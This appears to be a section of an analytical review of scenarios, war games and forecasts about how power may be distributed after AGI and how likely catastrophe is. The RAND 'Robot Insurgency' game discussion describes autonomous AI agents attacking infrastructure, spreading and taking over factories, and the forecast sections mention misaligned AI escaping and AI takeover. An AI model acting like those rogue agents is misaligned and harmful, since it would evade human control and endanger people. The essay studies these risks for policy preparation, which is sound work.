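The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues has two endings, but this does not imply that they are equally likely. They wrote the disastrous ending first, by repeatedly working out what seemed likely to happen next. They added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

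### Scenarios for policymakers

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has two scenarios, both written to support a policy. In the first, the United States has used stricter export controls and curbs on copying to secure the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants. The world economy comes to rely on American AI, more countries join the coalition that sets the rules, and the United States gains leverage to make China cooperate on AI governance. In the second, the United States does not act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts AI faster, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

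The gap in the second scenario is fairly similar to today's. The warning is mainly about what such a gap would mean once AI is much more powerful. Anthropic argues that close competition would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly, which is consistent with most game models of the race.

Neither scenario includes a misaligned AI that escapes, an American leader who misuses the lead, or a Chinese attack on American data centres. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, whereas the Conjecture team expects it to provoke a desperate rival. They may differ because Anthropic rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line, and without one China could still have some hope of recovering later.

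The Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes eight possible worlds rather than predicting one. They combine the two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain limited and uneven, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to catch up, and whether or not China is racing to the frontier. A single winner is most plausible if AI reaches superintelligence and catching up is hard. If AI remains limited and is easy to copy, several powers will probably stay close, and the country that uses AI best may gain the most.

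The question about China is unusual because China could be deceiving the United States about its strategy. In one version, China puts most of its effort into adopting AI and occasionally builds a large model to spur the United States into concentrating on the frontier. American officials who treated each such model as proof of a race would be spending money where China wanted them to. The essay also allows for a middle path, and for Chinese institutions that want different things.

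These studies also influence one another. The Centre for Future Generations sought feedback from other scenario writers, including the *AI 2027* team, and Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Several scenarios featuring a race between the United States and China are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies.

### Six ways power could stay divided

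The scenarios and earlier proposals suggest six plausible multipolar outcomes. They differ in who could build dangerous AI and what would restrain them.

| Outcome | Who could build dangerous AI | What would stop them | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between two powers | Both governments and their leading companies | Their own caution | One pulls ahead, a war, or an agreement |
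| Standoff held by threats of sabotage | The major powers, if they can hide the work | Sabotage by a rival | A secret project, sudden progress or a mistaken attack |
| Joint international project | The project itself, or a country working in secret | Shared control of the project and a ban on others | A member leaves or seizes the data centres |
| Treaty that limits or halts development | States that cheat, and smaller groups if costs fall | Inspections, control of chips and penalties | Cheating, better software or political change |
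| A few dominant companies | Those companies | Regulation, and customers who want reliable AI | A government takeover, a merger or one runaway leader |
| Wide diffusion | Almost any state, company or group with enough chips | Policing and better defences | A disaster followed by a crackdown |

Dangerous AI is controlled least reliably when two powers are rivals, because each government polices only itself. In Cold War 2, both countries deploy automated weapons while competing over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so a technical failure could look like an attack. Pavel and colleagues suggest that each side could reveal more about how it uses AI, and that unofficial talks between experts could build some trust. These measures would reduce the risk of accidental war but do less to prevent either country from losing control of its own AI.

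In a standoff such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage by a rival state is an outside check on AI projects, but only on those the rival objects to. Two governments that watched each other closely might both ignore a company selling a model that helped terrorists, because the company did not threaten the balance of power between them.

A joint project would put the most advanced work in one place under several governments. Some experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed favoured a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory. Others doubted that it could succeed and preferred permanent American leadership with a few trusted partners. A joint project improves safety mainly if its members close their national projects, since it would otherwise be one more contestant in the race. If the project broke up, several countries could also be closer to building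 AGI on their own than when it began, because their scientists would have learned a great deal from it.

A treaty's effect would depend heavily on how strict it was. The treaty in The Corked Bottle has patchy inspections, and both leading countries break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, led by the United States and China. It would limit the computing power used to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

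The treaty bans research because a limit on computing power weakens as software improves. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two thirds every year, a limit that was strict enough at the start would be 27 times too high after three years. But the research ban is harder to enforce than the limit, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect research.

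A world of a few dominant companies looks most like the present. In the Big AI scenario from Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the United States restricts open models after a series of deepfake scandals, investors demand closed ones, and a handful of firms take over the market. In one possible ending, those firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. Fewer people could misuse AI, but the public would depend on the judgement of a few executives. In The New '90s, the government instead takes control before the companies become too strong for it.

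The wide spread of AI may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how capable AI becomes. In Plateau, a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, AI progress stalls around 2026 and smaller, cheaper models spread everywhere. In one ending, progress never recovers. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations defend themselves with AI, and nobody manages to create a new biological weapon.

In the other ending, a company finds a way to make AI agents reliable, and four months later a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. The rival leaves out the software that turns the model into an agent and adds protections against retraining. Hobbyists soon write the missing software, and a research group removes the protections without weakening the model. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the publication of large models, but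 nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The scenario's four-month delay matches the recent average lag of open-weight models.

None of the six outcomes has to last. An accident could turn a rivalry into a treaty, as in The Corked Bottle, and distrust could then revive the rivalry. An arrangement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of surviving for 14 years. A forecast of how dangerous an outcome would be therefore needs a time period and a guess about what would come next.

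### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND's "Day After AGI" games test how officials might respond when an AI crisis begins. Each takes two hours and usually involves 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the standard version, they play the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend to the president how to respond. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

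By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds. Girven says the games are meant to prepare rather than predict. Notetakers record which questions divide the players, what abilities they wish the government had, and what plans they wish somebody had written.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a game about a race to AGI. The players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and wants government help.

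Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage supported more aggressive action, even though it would bypass normal government procedures. They also gave more weight to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about humanity's safety were willing to trade some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what AGI was, which determined how much time players believed they had.

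Abraham and colleagues' game model would predict this, since a bigger prize for being first gives a country more reason to accelerate. The exercise adds some evidence that experienced people reason this way when they have to give advice. It does not show that a belief in first-mover advantage causes aggression, because players who already distrusted China may have been quicker to accept both the belief and the aggressive options.

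A second game deals with loss of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025, and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

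The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both at once, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the chance of a good response in the second. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China to be in place before such a crisis. The channel for serious incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 could serve this purpose if it covers rogue AI.

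Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and better protecting military communications, but they often found that the government could not carry them out. They did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether anyone could shut them down selectively, and shutting down many of them would have required help from their manufacturers. Some players suggested weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Players disagreed about whether to ask the public to smash dangerous robots, because people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

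The game shows what could go wrong more clearly than what officials would do. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. One run had nine junior analysts among its 12 players and only one person with government experience. The game also confirmed to players in the second half that AI agents were to blame. A real government might never be that sure, and China might not believe that AI agents were responsible.

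A third game is closer to a world of wide diffusion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the game with 119 people. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups rush to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better monitoring to detect new diseases early. This would help whichever side was right, and it would limit the damage from dangerous AI, but it would not prevent anyone from building it.

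In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations during a crisis were too slow to help. Governments in the exercises also depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. The researchers suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. These findings favour preparing agreements and reporting duties before a crisis, especially if a few companies lead.

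### Games in which rivals play against each other

All players in the standard RAND game are on the American side, so the script determines what China does. Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, has at least four competing teams playing governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. The teams invest in AI research, adopt policies, negotiate and sometimes work against one another, and facilitators decide the results.

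Facilitators reviewed 43 games held over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the world less stable, and good endings nearly always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Weak cybersecurity let rivals catch up, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. Company teams and government teams often wanted different things, a conflict missing from models in which each country is one player.

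These patterns are plausible, but they are partly what the designers of Intelligence Rising set out to teach. They wanted the game to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. If the rules make unsafe AI likely to cause a disaster, teams that race will often cause one. Results are more informative when the rules did not require them, such as when players understood the danger and still failed to keep an agreement.

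The choice of opponent can shape a result as much as the rules do. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may be good at showing how China would attack, but it has much less data on whether China would attack at all, because Chinese leaders' decisions against an operation rarely leave a public record.

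### What role-play can show

Role-play is best at revealing what people have not thought about. A group that needs to shut down infected robots within the hour quickly discovers that nobody knows how. This is useful even if the crisis is very unlikely, because the same gap would matter in other emergencies. Role-play can also show which beliefs lie behind a disagreement, as it did in Two Moonshots.

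Crisis exercises are much less useful for showing how often something would happen. Suppose six runs of a game all ended with the same decision. Even if 39% of all possible groups would have decided differently, there would be about a 5% chance of this result, so six runs could not rule out a large minority. The real uncertainty is greater, because players are not a random sample of future officials and they know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Smith and colleagues also changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs, so the four games were not exact repeats.

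Designers influence an exercise's result before it starts by deciding whether a dangerous AI exists, how much the players know about it and which options the staff offer them. Robot Insurgency uses a loss-of-control scenario because the harm could be very large, but it acknowledges that it is unclear how such an event would happen. A two-hour meeting also favours quick reactions. It can show whether officials would call Beijing during a crisis, but not whether a treaty would still hold ten years later.

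A better test would change one assumption and keep the rest of the game the same. Smith and colleagues have suggested new versions of Robot Insurgency in which players can identify the attacker quickly or critical infrastructure is better protected. If groups that could identify the attacker quickly chose to work with China more often than groups that couldn't, that would be evidence about the value of fast identification, though neither set of games could show how likely a robot insurgency is.

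## Probability estimates and how they are built

Most direct probability estimates concern when AGI will arrive or whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Very few concern who will hold power after AGI arrives, and hardly anyone has estimated the chance of catastrophe under each distribution of power.

### The odds of a single winner

In about November 2025, 59 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave a 33% chance on the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Earlier, when the question had 54 forecasters, the figure was 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%. With so few forecasters, a handful who change their minds can move the result a long way.

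A play-money betting market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, gives a 64% chance that the first superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. Such an AI would not have to be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it might still lose to several governments acting together. If a second superintelligence appeared before then, the answer would be "no" even if one of the two later took over the world. The market's creator will settle the bet by personal judgement.

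The largest survey on a related question, by the Council on Foreign Relations, received 362 responses from April to June 2026, mostly from people with a background in foreign policy (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). Asked who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, 46% of respondents leaned towards two or three actors and 54% towards dozens.

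These figures are shares of respondents and, like the shares in Sytsma's simulations, are not probabilities. If 46 people out of 100 think an outcome is 55% likely and the other 54 think it is 10% likely, the average probability is about 31%, not 46%. The survey also had no option for a single winner, and the ability to build advanced AI is not the same as the power to overrule everyone else.

Only 10% of the answers were near the middle of the scale. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that this is because one camp expects progress to keep requiring more data, money and computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. Answers also varied by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. The older group made up 41% of the people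 who gave their age, so a younger sample might well have produced the opposite majority.

### Forecasts that bear on it indirectly

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, some of them about power. Forecasters normally have to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction, so the series leaves out some of the worst outcomes.

One question in the series is will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). In late 2025, forecasters put the chance at 6%. But in 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first group to build AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation, and 11% that it would be part of a government project. Both forecasts could be right if governments keep control of the companies or take them over.

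In 2024, Metaculus showed a 35% chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. If Fearon is right that no country can dominate a nuclear rival while deterrence holds, the chance that one country has won by force by then should be below 35%, because deterrence could fail without leaving anyone in charge. States could still create a singleton by agreement while deterrence holds.

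Metaculus forecasters also seem to expect too little economic growth for one country to outgrow the rest so soon after AGI, though only 35 people made the forecast. They expect the world economy to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, which would double output roughly every ten years. Davidson's argument requires output to double every couple of years.

### The odds of catastrophe

More people have estimated the risk of catastrophe, but their estimates usually depend on something other than who holds power. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if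 AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Rapid progress also makes a single winner more likely in the economic models. Someone who accepts those models might therefore expect single winners and catastrophes to occur together, but the panel's figures do not show whether concentrated power would itself add any danger.

The panel also answered a question closer to the risk of a power seizure. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen without AI-assisted coups and without either country dominating the world.

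Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. Extinction is a narrower event than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity or leaves people alive but powerless. Also, nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives two estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Given how much effort companies now put into safety, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its future, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war along the way. Together, these imply a total risk of about 44%.

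Two of Alexander's other estimates come closer to forecasting what happens under each distribution of power. He thinks the risk of doom is 20 percentage points lower with a good safety team that has years to work than with a mediocre team in a rush. He also gives a 5% chance each to self-destruction by biological weapons, nuclear weapons and slow social collapse during a 30-year pause agreed by the United States and China. He calls the 5% figures "fake", meaning that he made them up to take the risks of a pause seriously.

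An older survey reverses the conditional probability by asking how likely each scenario is, given that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) put this question to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. The 75 who replied gave a hostile AI that quickly gains world domination about the same median probability as each of four other scenarios, including war and misuse, with all five medians between 10% and 12.5%.

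A scenario's share of catastrophes doesn't measure how dangerous the scenario is once it begins. The share could be small because the scenario is safe, or because it is deadly but rarely happens. The researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### A forecast that covers both parts

Unusually, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives probabilities both for who holds power after an AGI race and for whether dangerous AI is then built or controlled. It predicts that the world will settle into a lasting arrangement at about the time someone builds superintelligence, and gives a 50% chance that this happens by the end of 2031. The calculation starts with what the leading project tries to achieve.

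| Outcome attempted | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe. Bids for dominance account for 50 percentage points of it, and attempts to share power account for about eight.

The author thinks a bid for dominance would be dangerous because a secret rush leaves little time for safety work and could provoke an attack if rivals discovered it. The bid might still stay secret long enough to succeed. Foreign inspections of the illegal Soviet biological weapons programme began two years after a defector revealed it, and an AI project might need only a few months. These are reasons to think a bid for dominance is more dangerous than an attempt to share power, but the author gives no calculation for the 1/4 or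 the 3/4.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Assumption | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| The chances of the two attempts are swapped | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Half of bids for dominance avoid catastrophe | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Half of both kinds of attempt avoid catastrophe | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Half of bids that avoid catastrophe end in shared power | 8% | 33% | 58% |

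If the leading project were twice as likely to seek a multipolar outcome as a unipolar one, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 58% to 42%. Making bids for dominance twice as likely to avoid catastrophe would also lower the chance to 42%. If both paths were equally safe, the choice between them would not affect the chance of catastrophe.

The benefit of the swap therefore depends on the 50-point difference in safety between the two paths. If the difference were only 20 points, the same as Alexander's gap between careful and rushed safety work, the swap would lower the chance of catastrophe by about seven points instead of 17.

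### Attempts and results

The last row of the second table deals with a problem in the original calculation. That calculation counts every bid for dominance that avoids catastrophe as a unipolar outcome, but two of the essay's stories could begin as such bids and end in outcomes the author classes as multipolar. In one, a government secretly seeks a decisive advantage, gets caught, and has to join an international project. In the other, a government gains the advantage and uses it to give everyone a roughly equal say.

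So the 2/3 is the chance of an attempt. The 1/4 and 3/4 measure the danger along each path and exclude the danger of the world it leads to.

Comparing the result with other forecasts is difficult for a similar reason. The author gives a 17% chance of a unipolar world, or singleton, but this rises to 40% among worlds that avoid catastrophe, which are the only ones many of the Metaculus questions consider. The author also counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe, although a world run by a single AI would be a singleton. If every catastrophe ended that way, the chance of a singleton would be 75%. The same beliefs could therefore lead to an estimate well below or well above the 33% on Metaculus.

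A commenter objected that the essay seems to assume either that AGI would give someone a widely recognised decisive advantage before it became an existential danger, or that people could align superintelligence well enough to survive while power shifted. The author replied that AI will most likely take over while countries are competing or failing to coordinate, and that the essay does not predict that people will probably gain a decisive advantage first. Gaining one would require the leading project to have both a large secret lead and a solution to alignment, which the author considers an unlikely combination.

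This reply explains why the figure for catastrophe is so high, but it doesn't address the possibility that AGI gives nobody a decisive advantage. In that case, a bid for dominance might fail and leave several powers in place. The author thinks it very unlikely that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and treats a worldwide moratorium as a delay of a few decades at most. Someone who expected a treaty to last would need to add another row to the calculation.

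### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Researchers often judge forecasters by their Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers can average these scores over hundreds of forecasts to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

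Nobody can build such a record on the world after AGI, because there may only ever be one case. If a single winner emerges, that result would favor a forecaster who gave it a 33% chance over one who gave it 17%, but only by a factor of about two. This is about as strong as the evidence from one toss landing heads that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

Vague questions make scoring harder still. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, June 2026) asked EA Forum users whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy more than 90% of the value that people could otherwise preserve. Tidmarsh explained in the comments that full agreement meant certainty. One user, Dawn Drescher, had chosen full agreement partly because the worst multipolar outcomes seemed even worse than losing 90% of the value. An answer could therefore reflect how likely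 the loss was, how bad it would be, or both.

In the comments on Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), Vasco Grilo said that his answers to many of the questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and that he distrusted forecasts people made in a few minutes. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes on the 15 statements in this second round, none of which was about how power would be distributed.

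Forecasts with several steps can also go wrong if the steps depend on one another. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the danger and was equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, that chance would cut a 20% risk of doom to 12%. He keeps his estimate at about 20%, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer and would mostly delay the danger. He admits he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

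Several forecasts that agree may share a source. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, on when AGI will arrive, and he was one of the 14 researchers on CaML's expert panel. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* matches its stories to the endings of *AI 2027* and to *Situational Awareness*. If the assumptions in those works are wrong, many of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

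### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a longer record. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 experts when AI would reach a list of milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts did remarkably well over the next several years. For example, they expected AI to write high school history essays in 2023. Only one result was outside their 90% ranges, because they had been too confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. But the article also says a second survey, in 2022, made their success look less impressive.

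Recent forecasts of AGI have changed quickly. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in June 2033. At some point in 2026, they expected it in November 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast moved later. His median for superintelligence was 2027 when he published *AI 2027*, but 2029 by the time Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the institute's panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact within nine months. A revision may simply reflect new information, but if large groups keep revising in the same direction, their earlier forecasts were probably too cautious.

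None of this tests whether anyone can forecast how power will be distributed. Someone might correctly predict when AI will automate research and still be wrong about whether governments will seize the companies, whether rivals will attack, or whether a leader will use its advantage.

### Events that could test the forecasts sooner

Forecasters could be scored on events whose outcomes should be known before it is settled who holds power. Brandt and Segal asked respondents which events would change their expectations about who could build advanced AI. The table presents four of these events as questions that would have clear answers.

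| Event | Expected effect | A question with a checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation of a leading AI company | Over 60% expected more concentration | Will the US government own most of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's AI business by the end of 2028? |
| A major open-source release | Over 65% expected more diffusion | Will an open-weight model lead Epoch AI's index on any day before 2029? |
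| A binding international treaty | 43% expected more concentration | Will the United States and China ratify a treaty that limits AI training by 2030? |
| A conflict between the United States and China | 53% expected more concentration | Will fighting between their armed forces kill at least 100 people by 2030? |

Some relevant forecasts already exist. In 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes would launch in February 2028, with a range from July 2026 to July 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

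A question's exact wording can exclude an event that matters. On 12 June 2026, two days after the institute's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restricted release because the models had already been released, but it was evidence that the government was willing to control who could use the most advanced AI.

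An early event is most useful if forecasters say in advance how it would change their view of the final outcome. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that the US government will nationalise a leading AI company. They think a single winner is 45% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't, so their overall estimate should be 27.5%. Once they know whether nationalisation has happened, they should move to 45% or 20% unless they have learned something else relevant. Their nationalisation forecast can then count towards a Brier score, but the two conditional estimates would remain untested.

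Forecasters could do the same for safety. They could predict how many weeks the leading company will test its next major model if it is more than six months ahead of its nearest rival, and how many if it is less than two months ahead. Companies release new models often enough for a record to build up within a few years, if outsiders can verify the size of the lead and the length of the tests.
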